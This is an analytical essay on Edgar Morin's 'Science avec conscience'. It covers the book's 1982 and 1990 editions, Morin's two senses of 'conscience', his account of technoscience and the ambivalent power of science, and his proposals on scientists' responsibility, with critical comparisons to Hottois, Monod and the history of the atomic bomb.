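# Edgar Morin's "Science avec conscience" and his critique of technoscience

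## The book, its two editions and the double meaning of its title

*Science avec conscience* is a collection of essays about science by the French sociologist and philosopher Edgar Morin. The Paris publisher Fayard released it in 1982, and Morin rearranged it for a new edition with Seuil in 1990. In brief, Morin argues that modern science has acquired enormous power over nature and people, while scientists have no good way of thinking about what that power is or who uses it. The title has a double meaning because the French word *conscience* means both "conscience" and "consciousness".

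Morin spent his career at the CNRS, France's national research body, and never wrote a doctoral thesis. In a 2018 interview with CNRS Le Journal, *Edgar Morin ou l'éloge de la pensée complexe*, he recalled that the CNRS had accepted his book on human attitudes to death, *L'Homme et la Mort* (1951), instead. In his main work, *La Méthode*, he asks how to reconnect the knowledge that separate disciplines keep apart. It runs to six volumes and some 2,500 pages, and took him nearly thirty years. Two volumes had appeared by 1982, and a third came out between the two editions of *Science avec conscience*. Morin died on 29 May 2026 at the age of 104, according to Boursorama's *Mort d'Edgar Morin, monument centenaire de la vie intellectuelle française* (2026). Zaretsky's appreciation in the American Jewish newspaper The Forward, *In the course of his 104 years, he resisted the Nazis* (2026), covers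 his part in the wartime Resistance as well as his writing.

### A book made from talks and articles

Morin assembled *Science avec conscience* mostly from separate articles and talks, whose origins he gives in a list that begins on page 317 (Morin, 1990). The earliest is a 1972 journal article and the latest is a paper for a bioethics conference in Milan in April 1988. Between them came talks to the Swiss society of natural sciences, former students of the École polytechnique (the leading French engineering school) and the Academy of Moral and Political Sciences.

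The opening essay, "Pour la science" ("For science"), first appeared in the newspaper Le Monde in four parts, from 5 to 8 January 1982. Towards the end, on page 32, Morin urges researchers to use the unhoped-for opportunity of a "grand colloque" to speak up as researchers. He does not name the event, presumably because Le Monde's readers would have known which one he meant. It was almost certainly the national colloquium on research and technology, which opened five days after the last instalment.

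The colloquium ran from 13 to 16 January 1982, after thirty-one regional meetings, according to *La loi sur la recherche de 1982* (Théry and Barré, 2001). Jean-François Théry, who joined the research ministry in 1982 and helped draft the law that followed, had described the colloquium in a lecture that he later published with the economist Rémi Barré. President François Mitterrand, whose Socialist government had come to power the previous spring, opened the national sessions, and his prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, closed them. In April the government presented its research bill to the upper house of parliament. The bill's explanatory statement, in *Projet de loi d'orientation et de programmation pour la recherche* (Sénat, 1982), credits the colloquium with inspiring the law and dates the debates from October 1981 to January 1982, evidently counting the regional meetings.

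The occasion explains some things in the essay that would otherwise look odd. The government was promising to raise research spending from 1.8% of national output to 2.5% by 1985, and to increase the civil research budget by 17.8% a year. Morin replies on page 30 that a research policy cannot consist only of more resources. It should also help the sciences change their way of thinking, and he underlines "also" because he wants to add to the spending, not replace it. He then turns, in the middle of an essay on the nature of scientific knowledge, to recruitment committees at the CNRS. He writes that two groups speak for researchers there, the senior professors (the "mandarins") and the trade unions, and that both smother what research ought to mean, which for him is exploration, questioning and risk.

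Théry considered it the colloquium's first achievement that researchers spoke, so in one sense Morin got what he asked for. But Théry also remembered the unions as being among the parties most determined to control what went into the law. It is hard to tell from these recollections whether anyone at the colloquium spoke in the way Morin had in mind, as neither an eminent figure nor a delegate.

Morin's diagnosis in the January 1982 essay is older than the Socialist government and its colloquium. On page 18 he sums up the state of science in three pairs: knowledge and ignorance grow together, benefits and harms grow together, and science becomes more powerful while scientists become more helpless before its power. The same pairs appear in nearly the same words on page 110, in his lecture to the Swiss scientists, which their society published in 1979. Morin seems to have reused the lecture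 for the newspaper.

### What changed in 1990

The copyright page of the new edition lists sixteen chapters under a Fayard copyright of 1982 and four, along with the preface, under a Seuil copyright of 1990. Morin explains in the preface that he replaced some of the original texts with more recent ones on the same themes and arranged the whole in two parts. The first part, which keeps the title of the book, has nine chapters on science as a social and moral problem and contains most of what Morin says about the fusion of science with technology and the state. The second, "Pour la pensée complexe" ("For complex thought"), has eleven chapters on order and disorder, systems, living organisation and the idea of a subject.

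The 1990 edition added two texts to each part, all drawn from earlier work. The first part gained "La connaissance de la connaissance scientifique" ("The knowledge of scientific knowledge"), which had appeared in a CNRS volume in 1986, and "Thèses sur la science et l'éthique" ("Theses on science and ethics"), the 1988 Milan paper. The second gained "Le défi de la complexité" ("The challenge of complexity"), which Morin assembled from two pieces of 1986 and 1987, and "L'inséparabilité de l'ordre et du désordre" ("The inseparability of order and disorder"), from a 1983 meeting in Geneva.

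Morin also dropped the foreword of the first edition, in which he had insisted on showing, with quotations, that he had already stated most of his ideas on science and complexity between 1958 and 1968. He admits on page 7 that being contested, misunderstood and marginal had caused him a grief that time had dulled but not consoled. By 1990 he felt less need to prove his priority because, he writes, many scientists now accepted ideas that had seemed impertinent in 1982, such as the idea that chaos can give rise to organisation. He names none of these scientists, so this is best taken as his own impression.

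The differences between the editions matter to anyone who wants to know what Morin thought in 1982. The copyright page separates old chapters from new ones, but it also carries a notice that the author has revised and modified the entire edition, so a sentence in a 1982 chapter may date from 1990. Morin dated the preface January 1990, so its vocabulary, including the word "techno-science" on page 8, belongs to that year.

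The revised edition of 1990 is the one that has circulated since. It is number 64 in the science series of Seuil's Points paperbacks, and Seuil was still reprinting it in October 2003. Maria D. Alexandre and Maria Alice Sampaio Dória translated it into Portuguese as *Ciência com consciência* for the Rio de Janeiro publisher Bertrand Brasil, which had reached an eighth edition by 2005; the catalogue number suggests that the first dates from about 1996. The Portuguese word *consciência* has the same two meanings as the French *conscience*. On page 9 of the French preface, Morin writes that science is not *only* scientific, meaning that it is also a social and historical affair. The corresponding page of the translation omits "only", so anyone quoting it would wrongly attribute to Morin the claim that science is not scientific.

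### Two kinds of conscience

Morin's title is a response to a line by François Rabelais, the sixteenth-century French writer, "Science sans conscience n'est que ruine de l'âme" ("Science without conscience is only the ruin of the soul"). The line comes from a letter in which the giant Gargantua advises his son on education, and "science" there means learning in general. French people know it as a proverb. Morin notes on page 10 that "conscience" in Rabelais's line means moral conscience.

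He then calls the precept prescientific, though he does not quite mean this as a dismissal. In his account, Rabelais ties knowledge to moral judgement, and modern science, which came later, could grow only by cutting that tie. It freed itself from value judgements and kept a single ethic, that of knowledge, under which the one duty is to know. But the knowledge it went on to produce now brings vast powers to manipulate and destroy, so scientists, citizens and humanity as a whole face the problem of controlling scientific activity ethically and politically. The precept therefore applies again, and Morin calls its new position "péri-scientifique", using the Greek prefix for "around". This may mean that morality has no more bearing than before on whether a result is true, but matters a great deal to the activity around the result, from the decision to pursue it to the use that others make of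 it.

Morin asserts the historical step in this argument without defending it, and another chapter of his book complicates it. On page 42 he writes that the founders of modern cosmology, from Kepler to Newton, explored nature out of a mystical conviction that the world was a rational and harmonious creation. People with such a conviction had hardly freed themselves from every value judgement. The claim still holds if it concerns only the rules by which scientists accept or reject a result, and not the reasons that drew them to the work. Morin needs only this narrower claim, because he wants to explain why science has no rule for when a scientist should stop.

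The second sense of *conscience* is intellectual. Morin defines it as the mind's capacity to reflect on itself, and he holds that scientific thought still cannot reflect on its own ambivalence (its capacity for good and for harm at once) or on the adventure it is engaged in. He explains the two senses side by side in the 1990 preface, where he quotes a sentence from his preface of April 1982 that had already set science without conscience beside an empirical science deprived of reflection. The back-cover text, which he signed, uses both meanings in one sentence: "Les sciences n'ont pas conscience qu'il leur manque une conscience." English needs two different words for this, roughly "the sciences are not conscious that they lack a conscience".

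Morin uses Albert Einstein as an example of a person who had a moral conscience but lacked the means of thinking about the place of science in society (pages 108 and 109). Morin adds that even the greatest genius would have lacked these means. Einstein first campaigned against all military preparations because he felt responsible to humanity. Later he pressed for the making of the atomic bomb and, in Morin's telling, felt even more responsible to humanity.

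The example does not prove quite that much. Between Einstein's two positions, Hitler came to power and nuclear fission made a German bomb conceivable. Einstein could have changed his mind in response to these events without having been blind to anything, and Morin does not discuss them. The example does support a more limited conclusion, that Einstein could not have decided what to do from his sense of responsibility alone, since it stayed the same while the actions it prompted were opposite.

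Morin does not describe the reverse case, but suppose a weapons physicist has read widely in the history of her field. She can explain how military budgets shaped the questions her laboratory studies, which assumptions she inherited from her teachers, and who will control the device she is building. She understands her position perfectly but does not care, so she has the second kind of conscience and none of the first. Morin wants both kinds joined to each other and to science. Rabelais wrote that science without conscience is the ruin of the soul, and at the end of the preface Morin rewrites the line to say that science without conscience, in both senses of the word, is now the ruin of man.

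### Disjunction, reduction and complex thought

Morin blames the missing self-awareness on a style of thinking with two operations, which he calls disjunction and reduction throughout the book. Disjunction means separating things in order to know them. On page 26 he describes it as isolating objects from one another, from their surroundings and from their observer. Reduction means explaining something varied or many-sided by its simplest elements or by what can be measured in it. Someone who thinks this way comes to treat the elements and measurements as the true reality and the whole as a kind of appearance.

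On page 27, Morin illustrates disjunction and reduction with the old quarrel over the nature of life. The vitalists, who held that living things obey a principle of their own, practised disjunction by refusing to consider how physics and chemistry organise an organism. Their opponents practised reduction by holding that life comes down to physical and chemical interactions. Morin calls the choice between the two positions mutilating.

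Morin uses the term "complex thought" for refusing this choice. It still means distinguishing and analysing, he writes on page 29, but also trying to restore the links between what has been distinguished: object and surroundings, part and whole, observer and observed. An organism, for example, contains only molecules, yet it reproduces and repairs itself, which its molecules cannot do separately. Morin gives the same example decades later in CNRS Le Journal. A biologist who thinks this way studies the chemistry and the organisation together, and expects each to help explain the other.

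Many biologists would answer that they never faced the choice, because one can take a cell apart without believing that the parts are all there is. Reduction is then a working method that implies no doctrine about what is real. Morin concedes much of this. He credits simplification with the most admirable discoveries of the natural sciences and objects only when people stop there. This mild position is hard to reject, but it risks being nearly empty. Morin saw the risk himself, and writes on page 312 that the worst simplification would be to keep repeating that everything is complex. By that standard, the phrase "complex thought" is useful only where he can identify a particular link that specialists have cut and show that cutting it did some damage.

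The link between science and the society around it matters most to Morin's critique. He argues on page 30 that the habits that served research so well also blind scientists to the technical, social and political nature of science. Physicists, for example, learn to leave the observer out of the observation. When they examine physics itself, including its laboratories, funders and uses, this training leads them to leave themselves out.

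## How science became technoscience, and why its power is ambivalent

If physicists did include themselves when they examined physics, Morin thinks, they would find that the power other people use well or badly begins in their own methods. He gives his reasons on pages 15 to 19 of "Pour la science", though not in the order in which they support one another. Put in that order, they run as follows:

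1. To experiment is to manipulate. An experimenter places something in artificial conditions and changes them to see what happens. French researchers even call an experiment "une manip".
2. Experimenters need technology, and new technology lets them do new experiments. Morin mentions particle accelerators and radio telescopes.
3. The technology that comes out of science transforms society.
4. Companies and governments in the transformed society pay for research and steer it towards their own ends.
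5. Each researcher holds only a crumb of the resulting power, and companies and governments gather the crumbs together.

Morin concludes from his account of experiments and technology that the capacity to manipulate lies inside science and is not added later by politicians. He also concludes that scientists produce "un pouvoir sur lequel ils n'ont pas de pouvoir", a power over which they have no power. He describes a loop that runs from science to technology, society and the state, in which each also acts back on the others. This loop hardly existed in the seventeenth century, because researchers were amateurs at the edge of society. Now they work in a massive institution at its centre, for funders who want the powers that research brings but do not share the scientific spirit.

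Morin's argument depends heavily on the claim that experiments are manipulations. The claim has some basis, because someone who shows that heating a sealed gas raises its pressure has also learned how to raise the pressure. Francis Bacon had already connected knowing causes with being able to intervene, as the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois points out in his encyclopedia entry *Technoscience*. But heating a flask is very different from manipulating a population, and Morin uses the same word for both. He needs to explain how people get from one to the other, and he tries to do so in a different chapter, on technology.

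### Benefits and harms from one source

Morin rejects as "stupid" the choice between a good science that brings only benefits and a bad one that brings only harm. He considers science ambivalent because its benefits and harms have the same source. He presents his examples on page 17 with decreasing certainty, as the evidence for them weakens. We *know*, since Hiroshima, that atomic energy could allow humanity to kill itself, and that even civil nuclear power carries social and political dangers as well as biological ones. We *sense* that genetic engineering may industrialise life as much as it makes industry biological. We *guess* that understanding brain chemistry will let people intervene in our feelings, intelligence and minds.

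Genetic engineering is still a good example. Hottois describes a line of mice that researchers have used since the 1980s to study how certain cancers begin. The mice are living animals, but the altered genes that make them useful for this research also allowed them to be patented as inventions, and the European Union and the United States came into conflict over them.

The three pairs in which Morin sums up the state of science are less balanced than they look. When he writes that ignorance grows with knowledge, he is sometimes complaining that specialists know nothing outside their field and that everyone else gives up trying to understand the world. Elsewhere, on pages 23 and 94, he means that discoveries show us how much we do not know, for example about the origin of the universe, and he counts this as progress. He also writes that scientific progress produces *as many* deadly or enslaving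 possibilities as beneficial ones, but nobody has counted them, and science can be ambivalent without the numbers being equal. The same research can lead to both a vaccine and a biological weapon, even if vaccines are far more common.

The remaining pair, in which science gains power while scientists become more helpless, leads Morin to write on page 35 that people once wanted to master nature and now have to master that mastery. He borrows the formula without saying from whom. He argues that the mastery is out of control and could end in annihilation, yet the authorities also control it too much. Both can be true because nation-states control the powers that science gives them, while no higher authority controls the nation-states.

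This describes nuclear weapons in 1982 rather well. The American and Soviet governments each tightly controlled their own warheads, but neither could end the arms race alone. The description is less convincing for a pesticide or a drug, because a higher authority, the government, can ban a company's product. The trouble there is more likely to be that the government acts late or listens too much to the company.

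### How control over things becomes control over people

In "Épistémologie de la technologie" ("Epistemology of technology", pp. 99–107), Morin begins by refusing to discuss technology by itself. He writes that people who isolate it turn it into an idol, including those who want to smash the idol. Hottois, in *La technoscience*, a text on the fear and love of technology, cites a similar warning from the 1950s by the philosopher Pierre Ducassé, who listed hostility, enthusiasm and indifference as typical but inadequate attitudes to technology. Morin proposes treating science, technology and industry as parts of one circular concept.

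He then explains how the purpose of an experiment can reverse. Scientists began by manipulating things to verify ideas, but once industry and the state take up their methods, people increasingly verify ideas to manipulate things. A scientist who torments rats, dogs and monkeys may sincerely believe he does it for knowledge alone, but his work also serves people with other aims. Those people build machines to serve humanity, then make human beings serve the machines. Morin compares the victims to a ram that believes it is leading the flock when it is obeying the shepherd and, in the end, the slaughterhouse.

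The machine is also a bad model for society. Morin describes an artificial machine as one that cannot tolerate disorder or repair itself, and that follows a programme set by engineers. Administrators who see society this way prize centralisation, specialisation and hierarchy, and they treat conflict and improvisation as faults. Morin counters with Mothé's studies of the Renault car works, where production would have stopped if the workers had followed management's instructions to the letter. He ends with the prospect of a state that keeps a complete computer file on every citizen. He fears that such a state, if controlled by a totalitarian party, would become a monster against which humanity might have to fight a decisive battle.

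Armies and churches were centralised and hierarchical long before computers existed, so machines can hardly be the origin of this way of thinking. The computer files are better evidence for Morin. Governments had always wanted to know about their subjects, and technology made this easier. Here one can trace, without relying on a double meaning of "manipulate", how a technique for handling information led to power over people.

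### Where the word "technoscience" comes from

Morin did all this without the word "technoscience". It does not appear in "Pour la science", the chapter on technology or the chapter on the researcher's responsibility, all of which date from the 1982 edition. He uses it in the 1990 preface and in the 1988 Milan paper (p. 116), where he equates "techno-science" with "big science", or research on an industrial scale.

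By then the word was at least ten years old. Hottois dates its first important appearance to his own 1978 article "Ethique et techno-science", and he recalls coining it (Hottois, 2018). The philosopher Xavier Guchet agrees that Hottois invented it, and in *Les technosciences* he dates Hottois's regular use of it from the mid-1970s (Guchet, 2011). Hottois objected that philosophers, from the Vienna Circle (a group of scientists and logicians between the wars) to Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn, had treated science mainly as a matter of language and theories. He wanted them to notice that scientists also build, handle and alter things.

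The same complaint could be made about Morin. In the talk that became chapter I.2, he discussed Popper, Kuhn and their successors at length. A listener who worked in a laboratory objected that Morin had not mentioned that researchers like himself can do certain things only if they can get the machines (pages 59 and 60). Morin told him he was quite right and called the omission a "zone de silence" in his talk.

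The two men also use the word differently. Hottois asks what human beings might make of themselves by technical means over a million years, while Morin is thinking of the last three centuries, in which research and power have grown together. Morin's use is closer to the usual French meaning, which Guchet describes as the domination of science by economic and industrial interests. *Toward a philosophy of technosciences* describes it more bluntly as the contamination of science by management and capitalism. But "contamination" implies that science was once pure, and Morin denies that experimental science was ever free of manipulation.

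Morin does not go as far as the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who helped popularise the term "technoscience" in the 1980s. According to Hottois, Latour attributes the worldwide success of the "technosciences" to political organisation rather than to general recognition that their results are true. Morin insists on page 25 that nobody can reduce science to its social conditions, because scientists keep testing their ideas against the world. In his later work, Hottois came closer to the title of Morin's book, writing that those who conduct technoscience form "a plural subject in need of a moral conscience".

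### From nuclear fission to the bomb

Morin refers to Hiroshima several times but never recounts the events that led to it, though they are the obvious test of his argument. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. By the spring of 1939 Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had found that the splitting releases more neutrons, which suggested that a chain reaction was possible. That August Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that someone might build an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one, began in 1942, and in August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

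Hahn and Strassmann found fission by causing it, which closely fits the claim that experiments are manipulations. Fission also shows the ambivalence of science, because the reaction that destroys a city in a bomb also heats the water in a power station. Science made the bomb possible, but building it took enormous plants to separate uranium and produce plutonium, and only a government at war was likely to pay for them. No government had asked Hahn and Strassmann to look for fission. The state became important in the loop only after the discovery, and it remained important after the war, when governments went on paying for large laboratories.

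The history fits less well with Morin's claim on page 116 that scientists are "totally" dispossessed of the powers that come from their laboratories. The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the bomb project by drafting the letter that Einstein signed. In July 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms and a chance to surrender, but it did not reach President Truman before the attack. Other physicists were heard. In June, a panel of four, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. So some scientists had influence, but those who wanted restraint had much less of it than those who wanted to go ahead.

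Morin partly admits this on the next page, where he calls scientists actors in military policy and says that Einstein asked Roosevelt to produce the "thermonuclear" bomb. He is wrong about Einstein's request. A thermonuclear weapon is a hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952. Einstein's letter concerned uranium and asked for closer contact with physicists and faster research. On page 109 Morin correctly uses "atomique".

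### Is knowledge neutral?

Someone who holds that knowledge is neutral can cite the same events. Uranium splits whether or not anyone knows it, and knowing it does not oblige anyone to build anything. Identifiable people made the decisions that led from Berlin in 1938 to Hiroshima in 1945, and they could have decided otherwise. Hahn and Strassmann could not have foreseen the outcome, and a rule against research with unforeseeable uses would forbid nearly all research. The defender of neutrality can also use Morin's idea of ambivalence against him. If good and harm come from the same knowledge, nobody can separate them in the laboratory, so it makes sense to control them where people apply the knowledge.

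Morin knew a simpler version of this defence from his colleagues. On page 18 he describes scientists who separate pure, disinterested science from technology, which can serve the best or the worst, and from bad politics, which perverts the use of science. Morin replies that blaming politicians lets researchers avoid seeing how science, technology, society and politics act on one another. That may well be why some people hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. His better reply is that the division does not match what researchers do, since they manipulate things in the laboratory, apply for government money and advise ministers.

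The events of early 1939 offer a clearer example than any of Morin's. Szilard asked Joliot to keep the results about neutrons secret, but Joliot's group published them. Within weeks, physicists in Germany and Britain had alerted their governments. The number of neutrons that uranium releases is a neutral fact, but researchers had to decide whether to publish it, with no politician involved, and their decision had consequences. The defence that science is neutral therefore holds for scientific knowledge, but not for much of what scientists do. It is still a good reason to regulate how science is used, as long as regulation doesn't stop there.

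Morin could accept most of this. On page 116 he says that science's early freedom from moral judgement was fruitful, but only while science was weak and under threat, and that science is now itself "dominante et menaçante". He objects to people who take a good rule for judging results and apply it to deciding what to do.

### "Science" or "the sciences"?

Nuclear physics may be too convenient an example for Morin. After the talk in chapter I.2, one listener questioned his habit of saying "la science" in the singular, and pointed out that in some civilisations knowledge had not led to technology (page 61). Another asked whether some sciences were more scientific than others. Morin answered that people who speak only of "science" become abstract and forget the differences, while people who speak only of "the sciences" pretend that they have nothing in common (page 67). He had taken his examples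 from physics because the other sciences treat it as their model.

On page 124 Morin lists what the sciences share, including the demand for objectivity and the use of mathematics. The list is a fair answer for a theory of knowledge, but it doesn't help the argument about power, because two fields can have the same standards of proof and give people very different abilities to change the world. Morin largely agrees with his listener about other civilisations. On page 72 he says that China invented gunpowder and the compass without great upheaval, whereas in Europe, where kings were fighting their nobles, the cannon helped bring down the lords' castles. If so, the loop depends on the kind of society in which the science develops.

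How well the loop describes science also depends on the field. One of the listeners, who spoke for the engineering sciences, said that researchers there look for what works and not for truth (page 79), so the loop fits their work fairly closely. Radio astronomers need expensive technology and public money, but they cannot manipulate the galaxies they study. Morin's own praise for Jane Goodall implies that some good science is not manipulation, since she learned more about chimpanzees by patiently watching them in the wild than experimenters had learned from caged ones (page 96).

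The claim about funding applies more widely. As another listener remarked, sending up a satellite to make observations requires a choice that is not scientific (page 77). The same is true of any field where somebody must pay for equipment, even if nobody expects the results to be useful. It matters least in pure mathematics, where a researcher may need little more than a salary and a library. But even there, research far from any application is not guaranteed to be harmless. In 1940 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy took comfort that no one had found a warlike purpose for number theory, but since the 1970s cryptographers have used it to protect secret messages.

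## Why scientists do not examine their own work, and what Morin proposes

Hardy could judge a proof in number theory better than almost anyone, but he could not use number theory to predict what people would one day do with it. Morin thinks every scientist has this limitation, which he calls a "tâche aveugle", or blind spot (pp. 19–20). He attributes it to scientific method, not to scientists' character. A measurement counts only if anyone who takes it gets the same result, so science leaves out the person measuring, along with their university, culture and period. Scientists can still think about science, but they cannot test those thoughts as they would test a hypothesis. Morin concludes that it is "scientifiquement impossible" for scientists to examine themselves.

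Morin credits the diagnosis to the German philosopher Edmund Husserl, who lectured on the crisis of the European sciences in 1935. Husserl's remedy was the "transcendental ego", a pure consciousness that he placed beneath all knowledge. Morin wants to bring back the actual scientist instead. On page 98, he calls Husserl exceptionally lucid about the crisis but dismisses the transcendental ego as an escape into the stratosphere.

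The claim of impossibility is too strong. In 1963 the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave students ordinary laboratory rats, telling some that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes and others that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The students who expected clever rats reported better results. The study used an orthodox method to examine the experimenters themselves. But studies like this treat the scientist only as a possible source of error. Rosenthal and Fode did not ask who pays for research on rats or what the funders hope to gain, which are the kinds of questions that mostly concern Morin.

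### Specialists, citizens and data banks

Specialisation makes the blind spot worse. On page 17 Morin raises the possibility of a "néo-obscurantisme", in which citizens leave it to scientists to think about the world, life and society, while the scientists have neither the time nor the concepts to do so. Knowledge then accumulates in data banks, where powerful institutions, above all the state, can process it without anyone having reflected on it. He believes the social sciences suffer most, because ideas such as "man" and "society" are divided among several disciplines, and some scholars then decide that the ideas were illusions. Morin asks on page 97 why anyone would give up the concept of man sooner than that of a rat or a flea.

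Morin offers this as a hypothesis and cites no surveys to support it. His history is also doubtful. He writes on page 125 that from the Greeks to the end of the nineteenth century, knowledge existed for people to understand and reflect on. But for most of that time few people could read, and fewer could have understood Newton, so most citizens have not lost an ability they once had. The change is clearer among scientists, none of whom, as Morin says on page 117, can now check everything the others produce. This affects their responsibility, because a chemist who cannot follow a neighbouring field cannot tell what her results will make possible there.

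### Can a scientist be responsible?

Morin takes up responsibility in his lecture to the Swiss scientists at a symposium on method (pp. 108–114), where he says that no method exists for this problem. He argues that only a conscious subject can be responsible, and that classical science eliminates the conscious subject (restated as a syllogism on p. 118). He concludes that responsibility is not a scientific idea and that the researcher is "irresponsable par principe et métier" (irresponsible by principle and by trade).

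The remark about the researcher doesn't follow. The rules of chess have no concept of responsibility either, but a chess player who smells smoke still ought to raise the alarm. For the remark to follow, Morin would need to add that people at work think only in the terms their work supplies, and he denies this in the 1988 Milan paper (pp. 115–123). He says there that scientists lead double or triple lives, because they are also private persons, citizens and sometimes believers, and that this keeps them from turning into Dr Strangelove, or into Josef Mengele, who experimented on prisoners at Auschwitz.

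The danger is that these other lives will stop influencing what scientists do at work. Morin thinks that bureaucracy and specialisation are already producing a general irresponsibility, which he compares with Adolf Eichmann's defence that he had obeyed orders. Following Hannah Arendt, he treats Eichmann as an ordinary bureaucrat in exceptional circumstances. The comparison is unfair to the specialists, because Morin's complaint is that they obey the machine without knowing where it is going, whereas Eichmann knew that his trains were taking people to death camps.

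A scientist with an active conscience faces a further difficulty, which Morin calls the ecology of action. Once somebody acts, other people react, and they may turn the act against its purpose, so good intentions are not enough. A campaign for peace can make war more likely, and a military build-up can prevent war by intimidating the enemy. Besnier (2003), in *Incertitudes scientifiques et responsabilités*, treats uncertainty slightly differently. He argues that new knowledge opens an unlimited space of responsibility because it keeps creating new areas of ignorance, and that the wise course is to decide where that space ends.

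Morin does not decide where it ends. He promises "pas de solutions, des voies" (no solutions, only paths), and tells scientists to stop seeing themselves as Moses, like Einstein, or as Jeremiah, like Oppenheimer, but also not to see themselves as Job on his dunghill. This would give little help to a young physicist wondering whether to accept a military grant. She would at least learn to distrust claims that a scientific theory of politics can settle the matter, which Morin considers an illusion.

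### The two gods

Morin ends "Pour la science" by saying that every scientist serves at least two gods (p. 35). One is the ethics of knowledge, under which everything must be sacrificed to the thirst to know. The other is civic and human ethics. Scientists long believed that the two agreed, which was easy to think when Galileo defied the Church. Morin argues that they now also conflict, because knowledge has crossed a limit nobody could foresee and can now bring death to everyone. The tree of knowledge, he writes, may collapse under the weight of its fruit and crush Adam, Eve and the unfortunate serpent.

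The phrase "ethics of knowledge" almost certainly comes from the French molecular biologist Jacques Monod, though Morin doesn't name him here. The two men moved in the same circles. Jean-Jacques Dorne recounts that Morin's book *Le Paradigme perdu* grew out of a talk at a 1972 colloquium on the unity of man, held under Monod's patronage. After Monod died in 1976, Bernardino Fantini used the phrase in the title of a selection of Monod's writings, *Pour une éthique de la connaissance* (1988).

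Monod (1970), in *Chance and Necessity*, starts from the rule that scientists must not mix value judgements with knowledge. He argues that this rule cannot be objective knowledge, because there was no objective knowledge until people adopted it. Accepting the rule is therefore a moral choice, and the value chosen is knowledge itself. Monod calls knowledge "the measure and guarantee for all other values", and hopes that a real socialism could rest on it.

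Morin keeps Monod's phrase but changes its meaning. For Monod, the main duty is honesty, which means keeping facts and values visibly apart whenever one speaks or acts. He insists that his ethic is a humanist one, and he does not say that researchers should pursue every experiment whatever the consequences. Monod thinks modern societies are sick because they have taken the power that science offers but refused its ethic, whereas Morin thinks that this ethic, on its own, is part of the trouble.

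Monod's version makes knowledge the measure of all other values, so it is hard to see which value could give a scientist reason to abandon an instructive but cruel experiment. Monod respects human beings as the creators of knowledge, which is a good reason not to exterminate them but a weaker reason to spare them smaller harms. Morin avoids this difficulty because his second god, civic ethics, does not depend on the first.

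Morin is less convincing when he says that the conflict is new. The Roman writer Celsus reports that doctors in ancient Alexandria cut open living prisoners to study their organs, and defended this as a way to find remedies for everyone else. The conflict is therefore older than nuclear weapons, which changed how many people could die. Morin is more convincing on page 113, where he says that scientists already serve several gods without noticing. He describes a researcher who is rigorous in the laboratory, but drives home recklessly and accepts political claims that he would scorn in his own field. Morin wants scientists to become conscious of this "polytheism of values", an expression that recalls the German sociologist Max Weber.

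### A science of science

Morin proposes a science of science to remove the blind spot (p. 25). It would include a study of how ideas combine, resist challenge and spread, and a sociology of science "more complex" than the science it examines. He also wants scientists to reform their way of thinking to restore the links that disjunction cuts. He says they can recover intellectual control of science only after this reform (p. 35).

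Morin seems to be asking scientists for the self-examination he has called impossible. In his Swiss lecture he even says that reflection must come from inside the scientific world and no longer be left to philosophers (p. 112). The two claims are consistent if self-examination is impossible only by the present method. Morin probably means this, because he agrees with the mathematician Jacob Bronowski that our concept of science is neither absolute nor eternal. As an example of the change he hopes for, he describes anthropologists who have begun to ask how they can judge another culture when they unconsciously carry the values of their own (p. 29).

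But Morin objected that nobody can verify ordinary reflection, so he should explain how the new science would verify its own reflection. In the book's last chapter he describes method as a matter of art and strategy, and reflection as the richest aptitude of thought (p. 313), but neither description provides a way to verify reflection.

Morin comes closer to an answer in his 1986 talk, where he says that objectivity comes from scientists' criticism of one another under shared rules, not from individual scientists, who can be as biased as anyone (p. 41). Reflection could work in the same way. A physicist may not notice the assumptions that her teachers gave her, but a historian or a foreign colleague may, and can document them through ordinary scholarship, using letters, budgets and the minutes of meetings. Morin had said in the Swiss lecture that there was no sociology of science, only fragmentary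 surveys and crude theories that reduce science to a product of society (p. 109). This was hard on the American sociologist Robert Merton, who had been studying the norms and rewards of scientists for decades.

Morin was so severe because he thought that a sociology of science must be scientifically more powerful than the sciences it studies. On page 25 he supports a similar requirement with two results from mathematical logic:

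- **Gödel.** Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, in its modern form, concerns any consistent formal system that has a definite list of axioms and includes basic arithmetic. Some statement in its language can be neither proved nor refuted within the system. Gödel numbered the formulas, so that statements about numbers could also serve as statements about proofs, and built a sentence G equivalent to "G has no proof in this system". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G.
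- **Tarski.** Alfred Tarski showed that a language of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, one could build a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not. To define truth for the language, one needs a richer language.

Morin infers from Gödel's and Tarski's theorems that a science of science must be a "meta-science" with a richer and broader point of view. But the theorems apply to formal languages with fixed rules, and science is not one, because physicists change their axioms, build new instruments and discuss their work in French or English. In Tarski's theorem, a "richer" language is one that can express more. The word doesn't refer to the power or wisdom of a discipline, so the theorem doesn't show that a discipline must be broader than science to study it. Gödel's proof also counts a little against Morin, because it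 works only if arithmetic can describe a great deal about its own proofs.

The comparison does suggest that people who study scientists have assumptions too, which somebody else may need to study, but this can be seen without a theorem. Morin accepts the point and says that his meta-science would never be final.

### Protecting deviants and controlling research

Morin's other proposals concern institutions, which he knows from long experience. On page 31 he recalls that France created the CNRS because the universities were too rigid for research, then set up another agency because the CNRS had become rigid too. In his own field, sociology, eminent professors used to choose young researchers as lords choose vassals. In the 1960s elected union members took over much of this power, and promotion by seniority followed. Morin thinks that even a committee of brilliant people will usually settle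 on the candidate to whom nobody objects, and he calls the result "médiocratie". In the 1986 talk he notes that Newton had his best ideas while plague kept Cambridge closed, and wonders whether the CNRS should shut for two years.

Morin asks institutions to keep rival theories alive in all their committees and to protect deviant researchers, accepting that some will turn out to be cranks (pp. 33–34). He wants each new project to begin under special protection, run by a very small group who share a passion for it even if they disagree about much else. Yet on the next page he also calls for citizens to control the state that controls them, and for scientists to regain control of science. By 1988 he was saying that science is too serious to leave to scientists alone and too dangerous to leave to statesmen (p. 123).

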